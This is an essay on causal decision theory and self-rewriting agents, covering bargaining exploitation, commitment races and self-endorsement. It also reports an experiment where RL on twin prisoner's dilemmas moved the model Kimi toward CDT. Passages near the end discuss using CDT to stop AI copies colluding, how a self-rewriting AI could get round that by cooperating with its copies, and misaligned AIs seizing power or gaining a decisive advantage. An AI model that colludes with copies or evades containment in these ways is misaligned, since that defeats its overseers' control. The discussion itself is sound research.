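The reader pointed out that by this reasoning Cohen would defect against his own copy, and Cohen agreed. He said he would rather be someone who cooperated, but saw no way to become that person without a lobotomy. He explained that this wish is just a preference for good luck, because if he is going to face a copy of himself, he would rather the copy were a cooperator. He would likewise want to become a bad person if he expected to meet someone who would destroy the world on finding that he was a good one.

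The reader agreed that nobody can change mathematics, but would cooperate anyway. If physics is deterministic, it is also already a fact which act you will perform, yet causal decision theorists still ask what would happen if you did something else. Cohen thought mathematics was still different, because the world varies with the act you choose and mathematics doesn't.

This is the old argument about CDT itself, and Cohen's plan makes the answer much harder to change later. A person who defects against her copy may read something that changes her mind, but the agent passes its causal standard on to everything it builds, even if Cohen is wrong. In a later discussion, somebody asked why the researchers who first worried about this didn't expect an AI to notice and fix the flaws in its decision theory along with its other flaws. One participant answered that decision theory is probably more like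 values than like beliefs about the world. Agents that start with CDT rewrite themselves into something different from agents that start with evidential decision theory (EDT), so becoming more intelligent needn't bring them together.

Another participant disagreed and compared decision theories with Bayesian priors, the probabilities a reasoner starts from before seeing any evidence. Reasoners with different priors often come to agree as they see more evidence, but one who gives something a probability of zero will never come to believe it. The comparison suits Cohen's critics, because a CDT agent in effect gives zero weight to any influence that isn't causal.

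The participant who likened decision theory to values also suggested an alternative to Cohen's plan. An AI could avoid actions that depend on a decision theory humans might reject on reflection, and help humans work out which theory they endorse. Such an AI would have to ask before rewriting itself. The participant had no opinion on whether this approach was more promising for decision theories than for values.

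### Bargaining over ten dollars

The critics' other main worry is about agents the successor will actually meet. In the Ultimatum Game, one player offers another a share of $10. If the other accepts, they divide the money as proposed, and if she refuses, neither gets anything.

Suppose a CDT agent makes the offer to an agent that follows logical decision theory (LDT), and the CDT agent can predict the reply. The LDT agent adopts a policy of refusing anything less than $9.99. The CDT agent would get $0 by offering $5 and one cent by offering $9.99, so it offers $9.99. The LDT agent foresaw this when it chose its policy, and it never has to refuse. Yudkowsky told Cohen in 2018 that LDT agents could take nearly all the gains from trade with a CDT agent in this way.

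Cohen asked whether a CDT agent free to rewrite itself could become unexploitable before any LDT rival appeared. Yudkowsky said it couldn't, because it would predict that the LDT agent would ignore the attempt. Whether the LDT agent would ignore it depends on how that agent arrives at its policy. Suppose the CDT agent is choosing between a stubborn successor, which never offers more than $5, and a pliable one, which will offer up to $9.99 if it has to.

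| Successor | Keeps, if the LDT agent adjusts its demand to the successor's code | Keeps, if the LDT agent refuses less than $9.99 whatever the parent builds |
|---|---|---|
| Stubborn | $5.00 | $0 |
| Pliable | $0.01 | $0.01 |

If the LDT agent adjusts its demand, the parent installs the stubborn program for the same reason it installs one-boxing code before a scan. Yudkowsky claims that the LDT agent won't adjust. It can work out that a CDT parent that expects a firm refusal will build the pliable successor, because a cent is better than nothing. So it refuses firmly, and the parent builds that successor.

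The parent can understand all this and still not avoid the problem. In its causal graph, nothing it builds affects an LDT agent that has already simulated its choice, so it takes that agent's refusal as given and builds the successor that does best in response. The blackmailing researcher with the agent's original code exploits the same flaw. An LDT parent would treat its own decision and the simulated one as a single decision, so it would build the stubborn successor, and the LDT agent would have no reason to hold out for $9.99.

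But the parent builds the pliable successor only if it is very sure that the refusal is firm. If it gives this a probability of h, the stubborn successor is worth (1 − h) × $5 and the pliable one $0.01, so h must be above 99.8%. A parent that rewrites itself before any LDT agent exists could hardly be that certain. A more moderate LDT agent would be harder to resist. If it refused anything under $7, a successor willing to offer up to $7 would keep $3, and the parent would prefer it to the stubborn one once h was above 40%. The $9.99 demand is therefore the least believable part of the argument, but a successor that regularly kept $3 out of $10 would still be a poor negotiator for its designers.

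### Who counts as offspring?

An LDT agent that refuses fair offers from programs built by CDT agents has to know which programs those are. Cohen thinks there is no good way to separate them from other programs. He assumes that a CDT agent will look for any future it can bring about in which a competent agent pursues the CDT agent's goals. So if the LDT agent treats some kind of agent fairly, the CDT agent will arrange for its successor to be of that kind. The successor needn't run on the same computer or resemble the original agent.

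He considers three definitions. The broadest covers every agent that comes into existence after a CDT agent, since the CDT agent's actions may have affected the later agent's chance of existing. Some humans have followed CDT, so under this definition the LDT agent would have to bully everyone.

It might instead look for agents that came into existence after a CDT agent with similar goals. But then no AI with humanlike goals could get a fair deal, whatever decision theory its designers chose, because CDT humans came first.

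The third definition covers agents that a CDT agent made on purpose, as judged by some rough rule of thumb, any agents that those agents made on purpose, and so on. It has to include these later generations because otherwise the parent would build a go-between and let it build the successor. But the definition also covers an AI if any of the people who worked on it follow CDT or deliberately gave it up. Cohen adds that a single distant ancestor who followed CDT would be enough, if none of the births since then were accidents.

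If any of these definitions were in use, humanity would already be in trouble, and building an LDT agent wouldn't help. Cohen doubts that competent agents behave this way.

The argument is strong against a rule with a sharp boundary, but less convincing against an LDT agent that judges each case by how likely it is that the program is stubborn only because its maker hoped to get around the refusal. That agent could treat a program that a CDT agent wrote last week very differently from one whose designer merely had a relative who two-boxed. The CDT agent would then look for less direct ways to create its successor, and the LDT agent would look for signs of them. It isn't obvious which would win.

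Yudkowsky argued instead that the successor is a recognisable algorithm and as easy to exploit as CDT. The LDT agent then wouldn't need to know anybody's ancestry. But if the LDT agent goes only by the successor's code, the parent can affect the LDT agent's behaviour by writing different code, and should write the stubborn program. To prevent the parent from influencing its refusal, the LDT agent has to base that refusal on where the code came from, which brings back Cohen's question.

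### Hidden histories and absent rivals

Linda Linsefors, another participant in the 2018 discussion, asked how the LDT agent would know the successor's history. The successor could pretend it had always reasoned like an LDT agent, or leave the other agent unsure.

An LDT agent may accept $5 from a CDT agent's descendant just because it is unsure who it is dealing with. Suppose that everyone the LDT agent meets offers it $5, and that a fraction c of them are disguised descendants of CDT agents, who would pay $9.99 if they foresaw a refusal. The rest would never pay more than $5. Refusing anything less than $9.99 earns the LDT agent an average of c × $9.99, and accepting earns it $5, so it does better to accept unless c is above about one half. This only works if the disguise is good, and an LDT agent much more intelligent than the descendants might see through it.

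Cohen also argues that punishing a program for its ancestry makes the problem unfair, a point offered only for readers who think decision theory should set unfair problems aside. The successor does suffer for something other than its own behaviour, but the parent has a weaker complaint, because the LDT agent refuses on account of how the parent would respond to a refusal. Calling the problem unfair excuses the decision theory, but the designers still lose their money.

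Cohen has one more reply that would make the others unnecessary. He argues that if the CDT agent is the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do more or less any intellectual task, and nothing limits its growth, it will gain a decisive advantage and prevent anyone from ever building a serious rival. He would count even an agent with limits as a success only if it could do the same. So he says that by the time designers know how to succeed, a better decision theory has nothing to add. He acknowledged that resting his case on this reply would concede a good deal to Yudkowsky.

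It would, since the successor would then be safe from exploitation only because no one was able to exploit it. The reply also depends on a single agent getting far ahead of all the others, and it doesn't cover agents that already exist elsewhere in the universe and might one day meet the successor.

### Causal agents can commit too

Yudkowsky summed up his position by saying that CDT agents, and the agents they build, lose all the "precommitment wars". DiGiovanni's *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) rejects the broader idea that agents with theories like LDT will systematically outcompete causal ones. A CDT agent can commit in advance to any policy worth having, if it has the chance. It can even cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma if the players can read each other's programs, by running a program that cooperates if the other player's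 code is identical to its own and defects otherwise.

One of DiGiovanni's examples comes from Nate Soares, who co-wrote the papers on FDT and on blackmail. Alice and Bob know that the market will offer them one of two trades, with equal probability. In one, Alice gains $1,000,000 and Bob loses $1, and in the other their places are reversed. If both agree to accept whichever trade comes up, each has an expected gain of $499,999.50. Soares counts this as an advantage of LDT. DiGiovanni replies that two CDT agents could commit to the same policy beforehand. If they couldn't, LDT would help only if Alice's and Bob's decisions were closely linked. Using the same theory isn't enough to ensure that, because they may still describe the problem differently or notice different evidence.

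A commenter asked whether a CDT agent that commits to acting like an LDT agent has in effect become one. DiGiovanni answered that it acts like one only where the commitment influences what other people predict. An agent that faces counterfactual mugging with no earlier opportunity to commit keeps its $100, and he expects selection to favour agents that do. Another commenter called the difference between LDT and son-of-CDT "just a technicality". DiGiovanni disagreed, because he sees no pressure on agents to adopt LDT's other recommendations.

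His argument doesn't help against rivals who already have the old code, but it casts doubt on whether the LDT agent can count on its $9.99. If the other side has committed to offering $5 and ignoring all demands, the two are in a commitment race, and both get nothing. DiGiovanni points out that choosing a policy without looking at the other player's doesn't remove the incentive to race.

He also doesn't think that a sense of fairness solves the problem. Yudkowsky once proposed that each side list outcomes, starting with the one it considers fair, with each later outcome worse for both sides but especially for the side making the list. If the fair outcome is (100, 100), with the side's own payoff first, the next might be (98, 99) and then (96, 98). Both sides move down their lists until they find an outcome they both accept. They lose something, but less than they would in a fight, and neither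 gains by starting with a greedier idea of fairness.

DiGiovanni likes the scheme but doubts that everyone would join it. He imagines a misaligned AI that is confident its aligned rival will back down. If both adopt the scheme, the rival has less to fear from a disagreement and may demand more, so the misaligned AI refuses to take part. This could happen whichever decision theories they follow.

Cohen's plan leaves problems like these to the CDT agent. A commenter asked DiGiovanni why humans shouldn't leave them to AI systems in general, which ought to be better at solving them. DiGiovanni thought some could wait. But an early AGI might have to bargain over high stakes before it was good at bargaining, and this is the worry about agents that commit themselves too soon. He considered it complacent to assume that such a system would understand commitment races better than human specialists.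 Humans might also make bad decisions about commitments and lock them into the first systems.

### What the critics would allow

Yudkowsky thinks the first AGI should have a limited job, which is to prevent the next AGI, built by somebody else three months later without proper alignment, from destroying the world. He thinks designers could plausibly get away with using CDT for that if the agent thinks only about things that are near in space, time and probability, isn't superintelligent in every domain, and isn't free to modify itself, because it might then lose the other restrictions. He considers CDT unsuitable for anything more ambitious, such as an AI that works out what humanity would want on reflection and acts on it.

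Yudkowsky would allow the CDT agent but forbid the rewrite, while Cohen's plan depends on the rewrite. Yudkowsky also thought that designers would need to understand LDT to know which restrictions to impose. He compared them to programmers choosing a sorting method. He would trust a programmer who understood a fast but tricky method and chose a simpler one because it was easier to debug, but not one who chose the simpler method because it was the best they could grasp.

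Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, said that the institute studied decision theory mainly because CDT and EDT both give strange and inconsistent advice, which suggests big gaps in our understanding of how decisions work. He hoped that filling the gaps would clarify how optimisation works in general. The fear that somebody would build CDT into an AI had never been the main reason, he said. The institute would have been content for an AI to arrive at good reasoning by accident, so long as the system was safe and its designers could still see the features that mattered for alignment.

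Others remember the institute's motives differently. According to a participant in the later discussion, Wei Dai described the early concern as a fear that building an AGI before solving decision theory could be catastrophic, because the AI might give in to threats from agents outside its causal reach, lose commitment races or fail to cooperate with other AIs. If that was the reason for the institute's work, Cohen's proposal directly challenges it. On Bensinger's account, the work would have been worth doing even if Cohen's plan were perfectly safe.

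### Training a language model to defect

Companies produce language models by training them, and the training may favour one decision theory without anybody having chosen it. This differs from the case discussed so far, in which designers choose a theory and write it into the agent. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas*, a forum post from 2026, describes an experiment with Moonshot AI's model Kimi K2.6. "RL" is reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned it a high score.

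The experimenters wrote 32 short scenarios in which Kimi plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against another instance of itself that is reading the same text. In one scenario, two stallholders at a fair each decide whether to hold their price or slash it. If both hold, each gets 1 point, and if both slash, each gets 0. If only one slashes, that one gets 2 and the other loses 1. Some scenarios offered 10 points instead of 2 for defecting alone. None of the 32 contained words like "prisoner" or "defect", but Kimi reliably recognised the game.

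At each of 70 training steps, Kimi answered every scenario 16 times. The experimenters scored each answer by its average result against the other 15, and reinforced it according to how far it was above or below the group's average. If 90% of a large group cooperate, a cooperator averages 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8 points, a defector averages 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and the whole group averages 0.9. The training therefore favours defection until nearly everyone defects and gets nothing. Kimi's average score fell during training, which one reader took as proof that the method was badly broken. The experimenters replied that ordinary reinforcement learning does this in games against copies, because it improves each answer as if the others were fixed.

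They were more interested in whether Kimi's opinions would change. They asked it 1,000 times to name the correct decision theory, and after training it was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT. They also used 130 questions from a benchmark that Oesterheld and others published in 2024, on which a model's answer can agree with CDT, EDT, both or neither. Twenty-four answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and two moved the other way. When asked whether it is irrational to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma against a twin, Kimi said yes 0 of 20 times before training and 18 of 20 afterwards.

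The new opinions depended on how the experimenters worded the question. When they asked whether LessWrong, the forum where many defenders of LDT write, recommends irrational behaviour in the same dilemma, the trained Kimi answered no all 20 times. One commenter doubted that such questions reveal a real preference, since a model may just give the answer it expects the user to want. Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, named FDT as the correct theory 100 times out of 100.

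The experimenters designed the setting to produce the effect with few resources, and they think it very unlikely that a company would train a model on such obvious copies of the dilemma. They caution that the pressure towards CDT may be much weaker in more varied training, and that further training might easily remove it. They have no good estimate of how large the effect would be in practice.

The experiment is even weaker evidence about self-rewriting, because Kimi did not choose its own weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The training algorithm changed them, and it scored each answer with the other instances held fixed, as a CDT agent does after it has been copied. A CDT agent choosing the weights before any instances were started would pick weights that make them cooperate, so the trained Kimi defects in the case where son-of-CDT would cooperate.

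Whether a CDT agent can rewrite itself matters for safety, because CDT might make a dangerous AI easier to contain. The experimenters note that misaligned models that follow CDT might find some ways of seizing power harder, although they might also be more inclined to fight one another. But an agent free to rewrite itself could install code that cooperates with every copy made afterwards. Designers who relied on CDT to stop copies of an AI from colluding would also have to prevent the AI from rewriting itself.

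Companies want the many instances of their models to work together, so commercial pressure may push models in the same direction as the rewrite. One commenter on the experiment expected this to produce models that behave like son-of-CDT, with no incentive to cooperate with distant agents. Another thought that training copies to cooperate would more likely move a model towards EDT or a form of LDT, because those are the theories in its training data that recommend cooperating.

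## Does a theory that recommends its own replacement refute itself?

Even if the rewrite worked perfectly, and the successor lost nothing to blackmailers, old copies or distant agents, some critics would still count it against causal decision theory (CDT) that a causal reasoner wants the rewrite. CDT is supposed to describe rational choice, yet an agent that followed it perfectly would begin by giving it up.

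### The argument from self-endorsement

Yudkowsky and Soares write that we should expect the correct decision theory to endorse its own use, and that CDT doesn't. Their argument has two premises:

1. According to CDT, an agent that expects to face predictors and can rewrite itself should stop following CDT.
2. The correct theory of rational choice would never advise an agent to stop following it.

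If CDT recommends its own replacement and a correct theory has to endorse itself, CDT is not the correct theory. Causal decision theorists can hardly deny the first premise, since it follows from ordinary causal reasoning about code. Simon Burgess, who divided Newcomb's problem into two stages, accepts it. So does James Joyce, author of *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory*, who said so to Yudkowsky or Soares in 2015. Both think it can be rational to be inconsistent over time, so they reject the second premise.

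Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to reserve the word "rational" for decision procedures that our best theory of action endorses. They give CDT credit because it can be used to identify its own flaws, but think this makes it a weak candidate for the theory of rational choice. That is partly a choice about how to use a word, and a causal decision theorist can use it differently. Their other arguments have more substance. Committing yourself in advance takes foresight and sometimes money, and they think that if it is rational to commit to an act, it should also be rational to act as though you had. They also ask us to imagine hiding decision theory textbooks from people we love, so that those people don't adopt the "correct" theory and end up worse off.

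Hiding the books would be odd but not incoherent. If an eccentric paid a million dollars to everyone who believed that the Earth was flat, a loving parent might hide the atlas from their children, but the Earth would still be round. Whether this comparison is fair depends on what a decision theory is for. Geography isn't meant to make anyone rich, but Yudkowsky and Soares think that rational choice means getting what you want, so a theory whose followers do worse has failed at its only purpose.

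They say this last thought gives the others their force. If agents needed to bind themselves to do well, they would probably endorse binding. Their premise also rules out more than CDT, because evidential decision theory (EDT) doesn't always endorse its own use either. An evidential reasoner who expects to face Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes would commit beforehand to leaving the thousand, and would even pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing whether the million was there.

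### Criterion and procedure

In November 2019 Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, challenged the premise in a long exchange with Rob Bensinger. It took place under *I’m Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, a thread in which Shlegeris, a member of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, took questions from readers.

Garfinkel pointed out that "CDT" can name either a criterion of rightness or a decision procedure. The criterion is the view that the rational choice is always the one with the best expected effects, and the procedure is the process an agent runs to decide. You can accept the criterion without thinking that anybody should run the procedure. Garfinkel was sympathetic to CDT but didn't think people should build AI systems that consistently act as it recommends, and he knew of no other supporter who thought they should.

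Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, separates the two in the same way, treating decision theory as an account of which acts one ought to perform, not of how one ought to reason when deciding. Yudkowsky and Soares separate them less sharply. They remark that the formula for EDT can be read as a constraint on an agent's probabilities, as advice on how to imagine each option, or as an algorithm that a person could follow and a programmer could build into a machine. Bensinger said that he and his colleagues also cared mainly about the criterion. That was partly why they had called their theory "functional" and not "algorithmic", since it concerns which acts an agent produces, however the agent arrives at them.

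The distinction exposes a gap in the argument. Suppose that agents who run the CDT procedure do worse over their lives than agents who run some other procedure, and that agents should run whichever procedure does best. It follows that they shouldn't run the CDT procedure. To conclude that the CDT criterion is false, you also have to assume that a true criterion never advises against its own procedure. Garfinkel called a criterion that does advise against its own procedure "self-effacing". He thought people accept or reject the extra assumption on intuition, and he knew of no other grounds for deciding.

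The agent that rewrites itself at 7am and meets an Omega who scans it at 8am shows where the criteria of CDT and functional decision theory (FDT) disagree:

| Decision | By the CDT criterion | By the FDT criterion |
|---|---|---|
| At 7am, installing code that will take one box | Rational | Rational |
| At 10am, taking one box as that code dictates | Irrational | Rational |
| At 10am, taking both boxes, having never made the rewrite | Rational | Irrational |

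The two criteria give the same verdict on the rewrite and differ only on which boxes to take. So a causal decision theorist can hold, without contradiction, that the parent was right to install the successor and that the successor then acts irrationally.

One criterion can also recommend different procedures to different agents. By the CDT criterion, an engineer who builds twin AIs and wants them to succeed should make them cooperate with each other. But a twin that later gets to choose its own procedure should choose one that defects, as should the agent that first considers rewriting itself after the copying. Garfinkel tentatively thought that the rival criteria mostly agree about what to build, though they may disagree about cooperation with agents beyond anyone's causal reach.

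### The comparison with utilitarianism

Moral philosophers are used to this kind of split. Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that produces the most welfare, but many people think utilitarianism advises against calculating the welfare effects of every act. Garfinkel mentioned that the calculation takes time and effort and that other people react badly to anyone who reasons that way. He quoted the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on consequentialism, according to which criteria can be "self-effacing without being self-refuting". He didn't see why theories of rational choice should meet a stricter standard, though he granted that CDT's advice against its own procedure is some intuitive evidence against CDT.

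Bensinger thought CDT was in a worse position than utilitarianism. A utilitarian who adopts a rule of thumb can still use utilitarianism to decide which rules to adopt and when to drop them. But a causal reasoner will go on doing badly unless it abandons CDT even as its standard for choosing among decision rules.

He is right about rules that only save effort, since a utilitarian who could calculate instantly would have no use for them. Rules that affect how other people react are different. Suppose people will confide in a utilitarian only if they can tell that she would keep their secrets. Each confidence does 100 units of good, and revealing the secret afterwards would do 1 more. If she is still prepared to fall back on utilitarianism, she will reveal the secret once she has heard it, so perceptive people will tell her nothing. She does the most good by becoming someone who would keep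 the secret even after noticing that revealing it would do more good.

She has then given up utilitarianism as completely as the causal reasoner gives up CDT, and for the same reason, that other people respond to what she would do. By her old criterion, she was right to become someone who keeps secrets, but each secret she keeps is a small wrong. Some people will feel that this counts against utilitarianism. Anyone who doesn't will find it hard to say why the causal reasoner's rewrite should refute CDT, unless they think, as Yudkowsky and Soares do, that a theory of rational choice must be judged by success in a way that a moral theory need not be.

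### A standard that its followers stop consulting

Bensinger also wondered what use a criterion would be if its followers were supposed to stop consulting it. He couldn't see what someone would gain by accepting CDT as the criterion and using FDT as the procedure, rather than simply accepting FDT. Garfinkel answered that nobody should hold that combination, because CDT recommends installing son-of-CDT in yourself, not FDT.

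CDT's criterion still has a role even though son-of-CDT doesn't apply it at each moment. The criterion picked out son-of-CDT as the successor, and people who can't rewrite themselves, which is nearly everyone, would still need it each time they chose.

Bensinger has a practical objection in the human case. A person can't install code, so she has to cultivate a disposition to take one box and stick to it with a thousand dollars in front of her. She will probably find this harder if she has spent years praising CDT and thinks of herself as a causal decision theorist. CDT may therefore give her a causal reason to stop praising it. Bensinger didn't claim that this would make CDT false, and said that if CDT were true in some substantive sense, people should admit it even if that made the switch harder. But he thought there was something off about calling two-boxing correct when a better prepared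 and more disciplined version of you would have taken one box. Garfinkel didn't find this very odd, because he thought it can be rational to commit yourself now to breaking the principles of rationality later.

Bensinger raised two further objections to CDT. A CDT agent needs to be able to modify itself to do well by CDT's own standard, and the theory it then adopts is a patchwork, although there are simpler theories that wouldn't recommend their own replacement. Garfinkel didn't see the patchwork as ugly, and doubted that a procedure's elegance has much to do with whether the criterion recommending it is true. This seems right, since the fastest methods of multiplying large numbers are messy and that doesn't count against arithmetic. The need for self-modification is harder to dismiss, because it means that two agents with the same beliefs and goals can do very differently by CDT's own standard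 just because only one of them can modify itself.

Garfinkel thought all this was outweighed by the principle that it is never rational to take a decision that will definitely make things worse. He thought no criterion could satisfy both that principle and the ban on self-effacing criteria, so he gave up the ban. Another participant asked whether anything was left to argue about, since Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting system can meet every condition people would like it to, and perhaps no criterion of rightness is perfect either. Garfinkel replied that people who discover such a conflict often just drop one of their beliefs. For example, someone who thinks that maximising happiness is always right and that torture is always wrong may find a case where the two conflict, but she needn't conclude that no act is ever right.

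Garfinkel allowed that the idea of a correct criterion might be nonsense. Bensinger asked what would make a criterion correct. We can check a claim about carbon atoms against the world, and a claim about chess against the rules. He was willing to give weight to a principle if it described something people ultimately value, or if following it helped them get what they value, but he thought CDT was not useful in this way.

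Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, tries to make usefulness a proper test of a decision theory. Greene compares a decision theorist to a pharmacist, who finds out what a drug does by giving it to people and controlling for everything else. The result depends on what we vary. In Joyce's version of Newcomb's problem, a psychologist stops you on Monday and offers you a thousand-dollar bill. The Friday before, he paid a million dollars into your bank account if he predicted that you would refuse it. If we vary the act and hold fixed whatever it doesn't cause, everyone who takes the bill ends up $1,000 better off than if they had refused. If we vary people's decision theory, those whose theory recommends refusing tend to get a million, and the others tend to get a thousand.

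Both experiments measure causes and effects, so Greene thinks that a causal decision theorist can favour one-boxing without adopting an evidential idea of expected utility. David Gauthier proposed in 1986 that a disposition to choose is rational only if no alternative disposition would lead the agent to expect more from its choices. By this test, a theory that recommends its own replacement fails. But the test begs the question against anyone who thinks we should compare acts rather than dispositions. They can reply that on Monday the money is either in your account or not, and you can only choose whether to take the bill.

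### Paying an agent to change its theory

The premise that a correct theory never advises its own replacement is doubtful, because a world could pay agents for the theories they follow. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a mind reader who gives $1,000,000 to anyone she predicts will follow EDT. Suppose she will read an FDT agent's code at 8am, and the agent can rewrite itself at 7am. If it keeps FDT, she gives it nothing. If it installs EDT, it gets the million but loses whatever EDT later gets wrong, such as the $1,000 worth of smoking it needlessly gives up in the smoking lesion problem. With that loss, the agent still gains $999,000 by switching, so FDT advises the switch. *On Functional Decision Theory* makes the same point about an engineer, who would be wise not to build an FDT agent for a world where somebody punishes such agents.

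You can invent a mind reader like this for any theory on which consequences matter, so unless the premise is restricted, it rules out every serious candidate.

Yudkowsky and Soares grant that no theory is safe from such mind readers. They claim only that, as far as they know, an FDT agent would keep FDT in fair problems. The premise would then be that a correct theory never recommends its own replacement because of a fair problem. But each theory has its own standard of fairness, and a CDT agent also keeps CDT wherever its results depend only on its physical act. *On Functional Decision Theory* points out that a causal decision theorist can call Newcomb's problem unfair, because the payoff depends partly on what is already in the opaque box, which the agent doesn't control.

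The two cases still differ, because the mind reader pays agents for using a particular procedure, whatever acts it leads to, whereas Newcomb's predictor pays them for taking one box, however they reach that choice. An FDT agent that installs EDT to please the mind reader has found no fault with FDT's recommendations about smoking or boxes. A CDT agent rewrites itself because the predictor withholds the million from agents who do what CDT recommends. The CDT agent's rewrite therefore seems to count much more against CDT than the FDT agent's switch counts against FDT.

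A causal decision theorist will answer that the predictor pays for a forecast, and that the act comes too late to earn anything. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that even if agents have no say in which procedure they run, they do have a say in what they do, and the predictor needs only a predictable act. This is the same dispute as in Newcomb's problem. If you think that taking both boxes costs the agent the million, you already have a reason to reject CDT without the rewrite. If you think it costs nothing, the rewrite won't give you a reason, because you will see the predictor as just another eccentric giving away money.

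### Tying your own hands

The causal decision theorist still has to explain what happens at the rewrite, and Schwarz offers an explanation in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*. Binding yourself to one-boxing before the prediction is uncontroversially wise, but when the time comes you will carry out the plan without weighing it against your information and goals, so you won't be making a decision. On Schwarz's view a rational agent can end up one-boxing but can't rationally decide to. The advice to bind yourself applies while you can still affect the contents of the box, and it has no bearing on what to choose if you are unbound once the contents are fixed.

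An agent can also want to bind itself in cases without a predictor. Meacham discusses a case in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve faster and faster, so that he finishes within two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her, and the whole apple is worth 1. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she will be expelled from Eden, which is worth −10. Whatever she does about the others, each piece makes her slightly better off, so whether she follows CDT or EDT, she takes them all and ends up at −9. If she could bind herself in advance to accept only the first ten pieces, she would get 0.999 and stay in Eden.

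Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne's excuse for such cases is that they trap only agents who can't bind themselves, and this would also cover CDT's advice to replace itself. An agent that could bind itself would not need a new theory, since a single act that CDT recommends would secure the outcome of the new theory's strategy. But the excuse can't be right as it stands because, as Elga pointed out to Meacham, it would also protect a theory that told you to maximise expected utility if you could bind yourself and to minimise it if you couldn't. Meacham adds a restriction that excludes such theories but not CDT, though he still thinks we should reject the excuse. Schwarz is more sympathetic to the idea that an ideally rational agent would be able to bind itself.

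It is also not always clear which way to bind yourself. Wolfgang Spohn has argued that we should all become one-boxers now, in case we ever face Newcomb's problem. Schwarz replies with Newcomb's Revenge, in which a demon puts the million in the opaque box only if she thinks you would take both boxes in the original problem. Everyone takes both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge, but committed one-boxers get $1,000 and two-boxers get $1,001,000. If both predictors are perfect and you will face one of them, a one-boxing disposition is better only if the chance of facing the vengeful one is below a threshold just under one half. A reader objected that vengeful demons are rare, while people judge each other's trustworthiness all the time. That is a reason to expect the successor to be a one-boxer in our world, but it depends on which predictors we are likely to meet, not on what rational choice is.

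An agent can also get much of the rewrite's benefit by changing its desires and keeping its theory. *On Functional Decision Theory* describes two prisoners who are clones. Each serves one year if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves ten. A selfish causal reasoner confesses. If she cares as much about her clone's sentence as her own, she compares the totals. If the clone stays silent, the total is two years if she stays silent and ten if she confesses. If the clone confesses, the total is ten either way. So she stays silent while still following CDT. Similarly, a causal reasoner expecting Omega's scan could give itself a strong enough distaste for taking the thousand that it would take only one box. It would then remain a causal decision theorist permanently, so it is less obvious that CDT must recommend abandoning CDT. The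 drawback is that the agent no longer wants what it used to want, and its old self would approve of the new desires only for their effect on Omega.

Schwarz's picture of binding also fits a person following a fixed plan better than it fits son-of-CDT, which calculates, learns, and deals with problems its parent never imagined. Schwarz notes that one might let the bound agent choose deliberately, by asking which acts suit the kind of agent that does well, and that this leads to theories like FDT. If son-of-CDT does deliberate, a causal decision theorist has to say that it decides irrationally when it thinks carefully about a box filled after the 8am scan and leaves the thousand behind, and that its parent was right to make it decide that way.

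## Is the split between earlier and later predictions a defect?

A causal decision theorist who takes this view thinks that the successor chooses badly after the 8am scan and well after the 6am scan. People who favour logical decision theory (LDT) think the reverse. Critics of causal decision theory (CDT) treat the successor's inconsistency as a fault in itself.

### The date of the rewrite

Suppose two agents face identical pairs of boxes, which Omega filled after scanning both agents at 8am. One agent rewrote itself at 7am and the other at 9am. Omega is 99% accurate about each of them. The early rewriter takes one box and can expect $990,000, while the late rewriter takes both and can expect $11,000, even though they have the same goals and know the same things about Omega's record. Arbital describes the rewrite as a moment of "magical significance" to the successor, and the complaint is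 that a good reasoner shouldn't need to know when it was rewritten to choose between boxes.

Causal decision theorists can reply that the date matters because it determines what the agent could affect, which is all that matters according to CDT. Similarly, a vaccination on Monday helps against an infection you meet on Wednesday but not one you caught on Sunday, though Monday is not special in itself. On this view, the parent applies the same test to every scan, and the split results from applying it consistently.

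I think this explains why the parent wrote the exception clause, but it doesn't justify the successor's later choices. By 10am both the 6am and 8am scans are over, and nothing the successor does can change either. At that point CDT would take both boxes in both cases, and LDT would take one box in both. Only the successor treats the cases differently. Schwarz, replying to a reader of *On Functional Decision Theory*, says that how you came to be in a situation usually has no bearing on what you should do in it. If that holds here, the successor can't be right both times. He and the critics agree that the successor treats like cases differently, but disagree about which case it gets wrong.

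This doesn't trouble a causal decision theorist who separates the criterion of rightness from the decision procedure, since leaving the thousand at 10am was never right by that criterion. But it does mean that the split is a fact about which code was worth writing at 7am, not about which boxes it is rational to take.

### "The worst of both worlds"

Rob Bensinger objected to son-of-CDT on two grounds. It gets less than functional decision theory (FDT), and it loses what he took to be the attraction of CDT, which is that CDT never tells you to do something that will definitely make things worse. He said that such a successor amounts to an updateless theory with some ugliness and some losses added, and asked why one wouldn't switch to the updateless theory instead.

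With a 99% accurate Omega, the three candidates compare as follows:

| | Average from an earlier prediction | Average from a later prediction | When it leaves a sure $1,000 behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT without a rewrite | $11,000 | $11,000 | Never |
| Son-of-CDT | $11,000 | $990,000 | Later predictions only |
| FDT | $990,000 | $990,000 | Both |

The successor falls between CDT and FDT, earning more than CDT and leaving the thousand behind less often than FDT. "Worst of both worlds" is fair only if the principle of taking the thousand is worthless unless you always follow it. If breaking the principle less often is better than breaking it more often, the successor is a compromise.

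Ben Garfinkel also points out that the successor's lapses count against CDT only if you accept both this principle and the ban on self-effacing criteria, and he thinks no criterion can satisfy both.

### Is the critic's argument circular?

The remaining objection is that CDT makes less money than FDT. Bensinger regarded this as the main objection to CDT, and thought its failure to endorse itself was secondary. Garfinkel answered that "gets the most utility" is ambiguous. If you judge the adoption of a policy by its causal effects, son-of-CDT gets the most by definition, because the parent chose it as the best policy on that measure. FDT gets more only if you also count what adopting a policy is correlated with but doesn't cause. A causal decision theorist doesn't count that, so the argument assumes what it is meant to prove.

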